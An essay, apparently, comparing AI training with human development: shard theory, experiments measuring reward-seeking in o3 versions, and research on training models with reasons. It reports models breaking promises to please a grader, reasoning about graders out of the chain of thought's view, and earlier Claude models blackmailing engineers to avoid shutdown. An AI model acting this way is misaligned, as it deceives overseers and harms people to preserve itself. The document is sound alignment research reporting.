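A model could come to resemble people through pretraining on human text, or through reinforcement learning, since the brain appears to use something similar. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who regard people as the best available evidence on how values form, built a theory on this second similarity. They predicted that an AI system trained with rewards would mostly come to care about things other than reward. Experiments on large reasoning models have since begun to test that prediction.

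### Shard theory

Turner and Pope call their account shard theory. A shard is a tendency that past rewards have shaped and that particular situations activate. In their example, a baby happens to get juice into its mouth. The sugar sets off a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever the baby was just doing, such as reaching for the pouch in front of it. After many repetitions, the child has a cluster of habits, and later plans, that lead to juice whenever juice is nearby. Other rewards build other clusters, concerned with friends, games or praise. An adult's values are the whole collection, and several shards may favor different actions at once.

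The theory assumes that most of the cortex starts without specific knowledge, that it learns a great deal by predicting its next sensory inputs, and that simple, genetically specified reward circuits strengthen some of its activity. A language model also starts with random parameters, learns by prediction and then receives rewards. Turner and Pope therefore state what connects the brain to the language model, as Bartha requires, rather than just listing similarities. They infer that a trained system will acquire many context-dependent values, tied to whatever accompanied reward during training.

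### From the algorithm to the prediction

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can have only one. He argues that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce agents motivated mainly by reward.

His argument begins with the learning rule. The simplest algorithms of the kind he discusses adjust a network like this:

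change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the chosen action more probable

Reward appears only as a multiplier, so the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it. If a robot gets a reward for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, training strengthens the processing that recognises rubbish and moves the arm. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater", much as McDermott proposed calling a program's main loop G0034. Under the new name, it is no longer obvious that an agent would want reward.

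Turner also points out that training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent has them and they help produce the rewarded action. A person who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" before eating it may become more inclined to pursue reward. The robot has had no such thoughts. If it put rubbish away in a blue room, nobody would expect it to come to love blue walls, and Turner asks why reward should be different.

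Reward training selects for wanting anything that always goes along with reward as strongly as it selects for wanting reward itself. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things all score equally well. This answers the objection that training should favour agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Another objection is based on proofs that certain algorithms always arrive at the policy with the most reward. These proofs require the learner to take account of every possibility, however remote, and real learners don't explore so thoroughly. A person who learned that way would have to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

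All of this follows from how the algorithms work and requires no evidence about people. It shows that reward does not automatically become an agent's goal, but reward could still become one. Some critics add that the learning rule is weaker evidence about an agent's goals than it seems, because a simple rule can train a network that itself plans how to obtain reward.

Turner's stronger prediction, that reward will be at most a secondary value, requires that other values form first and that the agent then acts to preserve them. A robot that already wants a clean floor would leave its own reward button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons. The evidence for these claims comes mainly from people. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward circuits directly because they already care about other things, such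 as dogs, and would stop caring about them if they did.

People are less clear evidence than this suggests. Turner accepts that some people value reward strongly and that many value it weakly. In a footnote, he expects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Contraception is just as ambiguous. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they don't try to have as many as possible, which fits Turner's claim that selecting for something needn't produce a desire for it. But a critic of shard theory notes that people who use contraception keep the enjoyable part of sex and avoid the pregnancies it used to lead to, which looks rather like pursuing reward for its own sake.

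Turner also names two conditions under which his prediction might fail. The first is training on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, which may all strengthen thinking about reward while each strengthens its own special skills only a little. The second is reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which he had not yet tried to analyse. Both conditions hold for the reasoning models that developers began to build about two years later.

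### What counts as reward in a brain

The best-known evidence that brains use reinforcement learning comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. With Peter Dayan and Read Montague, he proposed in 1997 that these cells signal a reward prediction error, which in its simplest form is

error = reward received + value expected from now on − value expected a moment ago

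Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1. An unexpected drop gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts juice, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 comes with the light. The juice itself now gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it fails to arrive the error is −1. The monkey's dopamine cells followed this pattern, firing at the juice early in training and at the light later, and falling briefly silent when expected juice did not come. Later experimenters showed that the signal can cause learning. When they stimulated dopamine cells in rats at the moment of a fully expected reward, the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

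Other results fit the formula less well. In 2017 researchers found that rats' dopamine cells responded when chocolate milk replaced vanilla milk, even though the rats valued the two equally. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to each drop grew with experience, which we would not expect from a standard prediction error. The researchers proposed that dopamine helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its probable cause. Defenders of the older account reply that it can explain many such findings if researchers correctly describe what the animal knows about the task.

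Shard theory could hold under either outcome, because it requires only some signal that strengthens what led to a reward. The analogy to AI training depends more on the outcome. GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, takes several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If half the answers pass a test worth 1 point, a passing answer gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 before any rescaling, which resembles a prediction error. But every token in that answer gets the same credit. If dopamine also carries information about flavours and causes, a brain learns from a much richer signal than GRPO provides.

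It is also unclear what "reward" refers to in people. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx describes a conflict between two requirements, that reward be a simple inborn signal that updates the learner and that it be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. The meaning of the claim that people don't pursue reward depends on which requirement is given priority. If reward means a burst of dopamine, the claim is true but not very informative, since most people who have ever lived had never heard of dopamine. If it means pleasure or approval, the claim is more informative, but many people plainly do pursue those. Turner writes that he doesn't know how pleasure and prediction error are related in the brain, so the human evidence can't settle which version of the claim should carry over to an AI system.

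### Byrnes and the inborn social drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with much of shard theory's account of learning. He divides the brain into a large part that learns during life and a much smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies rewards and other inborn signals. He disagrees with shard theory about the smaller part. He thinks people become kind, or at least care what others think of them, because its circuits reward them for specific social things, such as another person's relief or admiration. A program that rewards code for passing tests has no such circuits. He points to people with psychopathic traits, some of whom grow up in ordinary families but feel little guilt or concern. He expects an AI system trained without social drives to resemble them more than it resembles its developers.

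Some social motivation seems to be inborn. Within an hour of birth, babies turn their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than one with the features scrambled. In the 1950s Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys with two artificial mothers and found that they clung to the cloth-covered one even when only the bare wire one gave milk. Their attachment therefore can't have been a by-product of being rewarded with milk.

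The evidence for inborn moral preferences is weaker. A 2007 experiment found that most infants reached for a puppet that had helped another climb a hill over one that had pushed it down. When 37 laboratories repeated a version of the experiment, only 49% of infants chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. Experience also matters a great deal. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned young children from institutions to foster care or to the usual arrangements. Both groups presumably had the same inborn drives, but the children in foster care more often formed secure attachments.

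Turner answers objections like Byrnes's by arguing that genes can't specify much of what people value. No gene can contain a circuit that recognises a child's own sister, so the child has to learn who she is before it can care about her. The inborn rewards must therefore respond to crude signs, such as warmth, a smile or a face-like pattern, and learning turns these into love for particular people. If so, developers need to find out how crude rewards produce rich values, rather than write human values into a reward.

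This is a good argument against trying to specify every value in advance, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because a crude drive can still be specific. Rewards for warmth and smiles may lead to love for a sister, while equally crude rewards for passing tests may lead to different values. Turner has said that a full explanation of human kindness would identify the reward circuits and the childhood experiences they act on, and that he can supply only parts of it. Until someone supplies the rest, the human example gives no reason to expect kindness from a system with different rewards. At most, it supports the broader claim that rewards produce values related to whatever triggered the rewards.

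### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

In AI training, the reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what a model believes the grader prefers and observing how much its behaviour changed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

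They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only these preferences and never how an AI system responds to them, because the model might imitate the response. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

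The researchers first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, but this failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style often inferred that everyone else did too. Setting two parties against each other removes the ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of documents, then calculated

gap = ln (odds of a style when the grader prefers it) − ln (odds of that style when the other party prefers it)

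A positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the measure, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gap identified the right party in nearly every case. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party it was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed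 comparatively little, so later versions weren't just more responsive to the documents in general. The growth was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some more complicated tasks.

Quotation marks hardly matter to anyone, so Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing the task. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can finish its work only by using it. The documents describe either a grader that rewards finishing at any cost and leaders who insist on honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise this often:

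| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. A second scenario, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar contrast between the versions. However, the late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it break the promise much less often. That is no more reassuring, because its honesty then depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

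Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that hacked its reward in a racing game by learning to spin a boat in circles, without having any concept of reward. Conversely, a model might decide not to cheat on a test only because it expects the grader to notice. But the two can be connected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to tamper with the tests of their code. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

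### How far the o3 result extends

The o3 results come from a single training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that differences between the documents could make one party seem more persuasive than another, though this couldn't explain a change between versions fine-tuned on the same documents.

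*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the experiment did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that they needed many attempts to get the documents to work, so the negative result on a new model may reflect the method. It may also mean that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking only in some conditions. Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, but these two experiments can't support a claim that broad.

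There is some evidence that something like a concept of the grader affects behavior in at least one other model family. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 has different internal representations of environments that are easy to cheat in and those that are hard to cheat in. This difference grew over training, and the model increasingly reasoned about graders without writing that reasoning in its chain of thought. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

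The experiments don't quite measure what Turner was writing about. His reward optimizer gives up the task to get the reward, whereas a model that breaks a promise in order to finish its code gets both. In a transcript that fits his description more closely, the user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user and aimed for the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as a striking example, but on tests designed to reveal such behaviour, the early and late versions both acted to please the grader in about 40% of cases. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim.

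### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Several researchers have tried to explain which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If a trait doesn't change between one generation and the next except through selection, the equation is

change in average trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success

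Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about its grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training simply reproduced answers in proportion to their success, the 10% share would rise to 0.06 ÷ 0.51, or about 11.8%, after one round and to about half after 12 rounds. Real training is more complicated, but a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows the same tendency. A trait that had no effect on reward spread when it tended to accompany good actions and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no available action displayed the trait, it couldn't spread.

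That last result is consistent with Turner's point that training can't strengthen thoughts an agent never has. It also shows why pretraining matters. Turner's robot had no concept of reward, but a language model has trained on text about tests, examiners and reinforcement learning before it gets its first reward. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, likewise base their predictions on how far a pattern of thought causes its own selection and how likely it was to begin with.

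Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that separates and measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Pleasing the grader is one such strategy, because every environment has a grader.

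A simple count shows why. Suppose a developer runs a total of 10,000 training attempts, and the model thinks about its grader in 1% of them, or 100. In the other 9,900, it uses a skill specific to the environment. With 10 environments, each skill is practiced in 990 attempts, far more than the 100 for grader-pleasing. With 1,000 environments, each skill is practiced in only about 10, while grader-pleasing still gets 100. The two are equal at about 100 environments. If the model began by thinking about its grader in only 0.1% of attempts, they would be equal at about 1,000. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a more careful toy model, where enough variety in environments can make up for a low starting rate of reward-seeking.

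The count assumes that skills don't carry over between environments. If learning to write honest, working code in one setting helps in a thousand others, then doing the task properly is also a general strategy, and more varied training would also reinforce it. The o3 experiment can't show which is true because it compared earlier and later points in one run, where the later versions had received more training rather than more varied training for the same computation. To test the prediction, developers would have to train copies of one model for equally long on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task and measure the gap in each.

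### Shard theory after the experiments

The o3 results count against Turner's forecast that reward would be a weak, secondary motive, and more strongly against his 2022 conclusion that he saw no strong reason to focus on reward optimizers. Højmark and colleagues found a motive strong enough to override a promise. Turner has since defended the essay by arguing that most reported cheating consists of finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into the code, rather than seeking reward for its own sake. This fairly describes many cases, but a model that changes its behaviour when it learns something new about its grader is doing more than repeating a solution that worked before.

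The results are consistent with the central mechanism. If reward automatically became the goal of anything trained on it, the early version of o3 should have been about as sensitive to its grader as the late one, and Olmo 3 should have been sensitive too. A defender of shard theory could describe the late o3 as having acquired a grader-pleasing shard, strengthened by many tasks and active mainly in settings that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with context. But this description came after the result, and shard theory would have fit the opposite result at least as easily. The theory becomes informative only if someone uses it to predict *which* shards will dominate, as van der Weij and colleagues are trying to do with measurements of the training itself.

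No one could have made that prediction from the human example either. Someone who thinks of a child who loves its sister will expect values directed at the world, while someone who thinks of a student who asks only what will be in the exam will expect reward-seeking. Both kinds of motivation are common and fit what is known about dopamine and social drives. The better clue in Turner's essay was his remark about broad training, which he reached by considering what the algorithm would strengthen, without reference to people.

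## Raising a model like a child: reasons and rules

The human examples in shard theory are mostly about reward, but parents also explain to their children why hitting is wrong, and hope the explanation will still have an effect when nobody is watching. Some developers hope for something similar from language models, so they train the models on the reasons for good behaviour as well as on examples of it.

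### Turing's child machine

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's mind. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and would therefore be fairly easy to program. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

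Some of the teaching would consist of rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. But Turing thought these signals could be only part of the process because they convey so little information. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who receives a blow for every wrong guess. If the text has 200 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,024, the child needs ten perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions per word, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and 2,000 questions to learn a text that a teacher who can speak could recite.

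Turing concluded that the machine needed another channel, such as a symbolic language. This conclusion follows from how much information a signal can carry, so it applies to any learner that understands the language, whether or not it resembles a child. Turing also expected the machine's education to differ from a child's, since a machine without legs couldn't be asked to go out and fill the coal scuttle.

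### Upbringing in developers' documents

In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it intends for the model. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, told an audience at Yale Law School that it may be better understood as a guide to raising the model than as a law for the model to follow. In the talk, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026), he adds that the document's more important use is in creating and grading training data. He uses the comparison with raising a child to explain to lawyers what kind of document it is, and the training does not depend on the comparison.

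*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mentions parents only briefly, and it too uses the comparison carefully, as an explanation. It says that shaping Claude's personality "has analogies to parents raising a child" but is also quite different, because Anthropic has a commercial incentive and much greater influence over Claude than a parent has over a child.

Amanda Askell, the other lead author, went further in an interview with W Magazine, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026). She said developers should at the very least teach models to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good", and that skipping that step "seems kind of crazy". She uses the comparison to justify the method, but only as the obvious thing to try first. She also limits the comparison, since she would trace a person's traits to childhood but traces Claude's to its training.

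The constitution's main argument for explaining rules rests on Claude's abilities and the effects of training, and has little to do with children. Askell and colleagues grant that firm rules are predictable and hard to manipulate, and they keep a few, but they generally prefer good judgment for two reasons. One is that Claude is highly capable, and people trust experienced professionals to use their judgment without a checklist. The other, which researchers can test on models, is that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change its broader understanding of itself. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

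Near its end, the constitution also claims that human values "merely imposed on us by others seem likely to be brittle", while values that someone has examined and endorsed are more robust. This is its clearest use of human psychology as a justification. The passages making these arguments cite no research on child development.

OpenAI makes a similar case without mentioning upbringing. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn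 those values and will share results later. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still sees rules of action in the new version, whereas the constitution emphasises character. He regrets the removal of sections that asked the model to love humanity and be curious.

### What explanations do for children

The closest research on children is about discipline. In the 1960s the psychologists Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein distinguished three ways in which parents respond to misbehaviour. Power assertion uses force, threats or the loss of privileges. Love withdrawal means ignoring or rejecting the child. Induction means explaining the effects of the child's behaviour, especially on other people, as when a mother points out that her son's push made his friend fall and cry. Hoffman held that induction best promotes moral internalisation, in which a child comes to follow a standard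 without fear of punishment or hope of reward.

Hoffman also proposed that an explanation works by drawing the child's attention to the victim, which arouses empathy, and by making clear that the child caused the distress, which turns the empathy into guilt. In his account, the child later remembers the message but not who delivered it, so the standard feels like the child's own. A threat instead directs the child's attention to what will happen to him. Hoffman accepted that a parent may need some pressure to make a child listen at all.

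The evidence was uneven from the start. In Hoffman and Saltzstein's 1967 study of seventh-grade pupils, middle-class children whose mothers used induction tended to show stronger signs of moral development, while those whose mothers used power assertion tended to show weaker ones. The study found few such links in working-class families. In 1994 Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued that no single method works best everywhere, because the effect depends on the misdeed, the child's age and temperament, and the parent. To internalise a parent's message, they argued, a child must first perceive it accurately and then accept it, so a child who understands an explanation may still reject it as unfair.

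The associations are also small. In 2017 Martin Pinquart combined 1,435 studies of parenting and behaviour problems such as aggression. He found very small to small associations between fewer problems and parental warmth, respect for the child's autonomy, and an authoritative style, which combines warmth with firm rules and reasons for them. For scale, a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation between children. These measures cover more than whether parents explain their rules, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of explaining.

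Even a reliable correlation might not be caused by the explanations. Parents share genes with their biological children, so an even-tempered mother may explain more and also pass on her even temper. Her explanations and her child's temper would then be correlated even if the explanations had no effect. Children also influence their parents, since a child who listens is easier to reason with. In a 1986 experiment, Hugh Lytton and colleagues had mothers of boys with and without serious conduct problems interact with their own sons and with other women's sons. Both groups of mothers gave more commands and negative responses to the boys with conduct problems.

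Following families over time helps a little. Daniel Choe, Sheryl Olson and Arnold Sameroff studied 241 children and reported in 2013 that more induction at age three predicted fewer behaviour problems at five and a half. But problems at three also predicted more physical punishment later, so influence seems to run both ways, and the design doesn't rule out shared genes as an explanation. Laboratory experiments can rule them out by assigning children at random. In one that Leon Kuczynski published in 1983, nine- and ten-year-olds who heard how their behaviour would affect someone else complied better when left alone than children who heard only a prohibition. This supports Hoffman, but only over a single session, which is much shorter than the time character takes to form.

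### Right actions with and without reasons

Developers can give copies of one model different upbringings, an experiment psychologists can't run with children. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

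They then generated many similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model rejected the bad option, and fine-tuned the model on them. Every example showed the right action in almost the same situation as the test, yet the rate fell only to 15%. For a second set, they gave the model an extra instruction when generating answers, such as to think carefully about its role and oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, much as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. The model also rejected the bad option in these answers, but in more of them it discussed the ethics of the choice instead of ignoring that option.

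| Training data | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right actions, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%, because repeating some of the measurements with every set cut to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results. But the two sets differ in the behavior they show as well as the reasons they give. In one of the better answers, for example, the model objects openly to an unfair decision and looks for proper channels. A stricter baseline would keep the better answers and delete only their explanations.

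The advice in the table comes from conversations in which the model helps a user think through a dilemma. These conversations are much less like the test, where the model itself has to act, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas the model faces itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Training on the test's kind of dilemma can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

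An ablation by Kutasov and colleagues complicates the claim that reasons are what improve a model's behavior. Claude drafted each piece of advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section in view. A model trained on the unrevised drafts misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no training, even though the drafts also gave advice about ethical problems and presumably contained reasons. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better conclusions or closer agreement with a single document, and the ablation can't show which of these mattered.

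### Teaching the principles before the examples

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before any fine-tuning on conversations. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Some of the stories showed characters with good mental health, who set boundaries or handled self-criticism, on the theory that the model would generalise as a psychologically healthy person does. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect, so this isn't yet evidence for the psychological theory.

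The models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A reader of Grusec and Goodnow might compare this to a child who understands a parent's message but doesn't accept it. Kutasov and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the model hasn't fully adopted the character called Claude.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more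 pro-American positions on political questions. Since the cheese examples were identical, the difference must come from the documents. Models trained only on the documents showed the values less strongly, so the examples contributed too.

They used the same method to reduce blackmail and similar misconduct by an AI agent that learns it may be replaced. The documents and fine-tuning together reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on good conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, however, this simpler method matched the combined one on Qwen3-32B, and both rates approached zero.

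The test was also closer to the training than it looks. The training conversations were short and had nothing to do with running a company's email, but the documents discussed the test's central issue, self-preservation, directly and at length. They explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

The comparison that bears most directly on reasons and rules used three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave the rules alone. Another added the values behind each rule, and the third added detailed subrules of the same total length. The training data were equal in size for all three. Both additions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules, so a good part of the benefit may come from saying more of any relevant kind. The reasons had an advantage on one measure, how often a model twisted its own safety policy into an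 excuse for harm:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is good evidence that adding reasons can work better than adding rules of equal length. But it covers only one kind of bad reasoning in two models of the same family, and on Qwen3 the two additions differ by only two points.

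### Explanations without a childhood

Turing's point about information accounts for much of this. Suppose that eight different values would all produce the same preferences about cheese. A thousand more preferences of that kind would leave all eight possible, but one sentence naming the value would identify it, providing log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information. Li and colleagues give essentially this explanation, arguing that examples alone leave open how the model should generalise, especially when developers want it to learn complex principles.

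Variety in training data helps even when nobody adds a reason. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary training conversations containing harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and made the surrounding instructions more varied. The model then improved somewhat faster on the blackmail scenarios and similar ones during reinforcement learning. Variety may also explain part of the success of advice about many kinds of dilemma.

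The order of training might also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes adding documents about compassion after a model's main pretraining, and suggests that they may have more influence because the model learns them last. But mixing such documents in throughout pretraining might work better.

Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant as a character offers another explanation. In human writing, people who thoughtfully explain why they won't blackmail a colleague seldom do it. Training a model to produce such explanations may therefore select a character that behaves as those people usually do. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a different name, which suggests that much of its safety training was tied to the character. This explanation uses human psychology, but it doesn't address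 how people become good.

Kutasov and colleagues report that training a model on highly ethical answers reduced misbehaviour more when an instruction to stop at nothing was placed before the answers. They explain that the instruction makes bad behaviour more likely, so training has to push harder against it. This technique has no obvious counterpart in raising a child, since few parents would begin a lesson on honesty by telling the child to be ruthless.

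### Where the support comes from

Nearly all the support for training on reasons comes from the training experiments, whose results would stand even if Hoffman were wrong about children. The experiments are also better controlled than most research on parents, because copies of a model start with identical parameters and a copy that behaves badly doesn't get worse training as a result.

The method also fits Hoffman's theory imperfectly. Induction follows something the child has done and works by arousing empathy for the victim, whereas most of the fine-tuning examples show the model behaving well or advising someone else. The instruction that produced the best dilemma transcripts mentioned uncertainty, transparency and respect for established rules, but not the feelings of anyone harmed. Researchers could test Hoffman's idea on a model by writing two sets of explanations, equal in length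 and quality, for the same good actions. One set would be about the effects on other people and the other about rules and legitimate authority. If the first set produced better behaviour in unfamiliar situations, his theory would gain some relevance to AI training. The information argument gives no reason to expect a difference if both sets are equally specific.

The constitution's claim that imposed values are brittle needs its own test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, without basing the method mainly on a document like the constitution. Results improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, and the model resisted attempts to steer it towards harm. Values can apparently hold up fairly well without the kind of explanation the constitution gives, although nobody has compared the two companies' methods on the same model.

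A modest version of Askell's argument still holds. People usually try to pass on values by explaining them, so explanation was a sensible thing to try on a system that had learned from their writing. But the argument can't show whether the resulting values will last. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and a model that seeks its grader's approval could learn to write admirable reasons because the grader rewards them. Højmark and colleagues' experiment offers a way to check. Researchers could train one copy of a model on reasons and another only on good actions, lead each to believe that its grader rewards finishing a task by any means, and count how often each breaks a promise.
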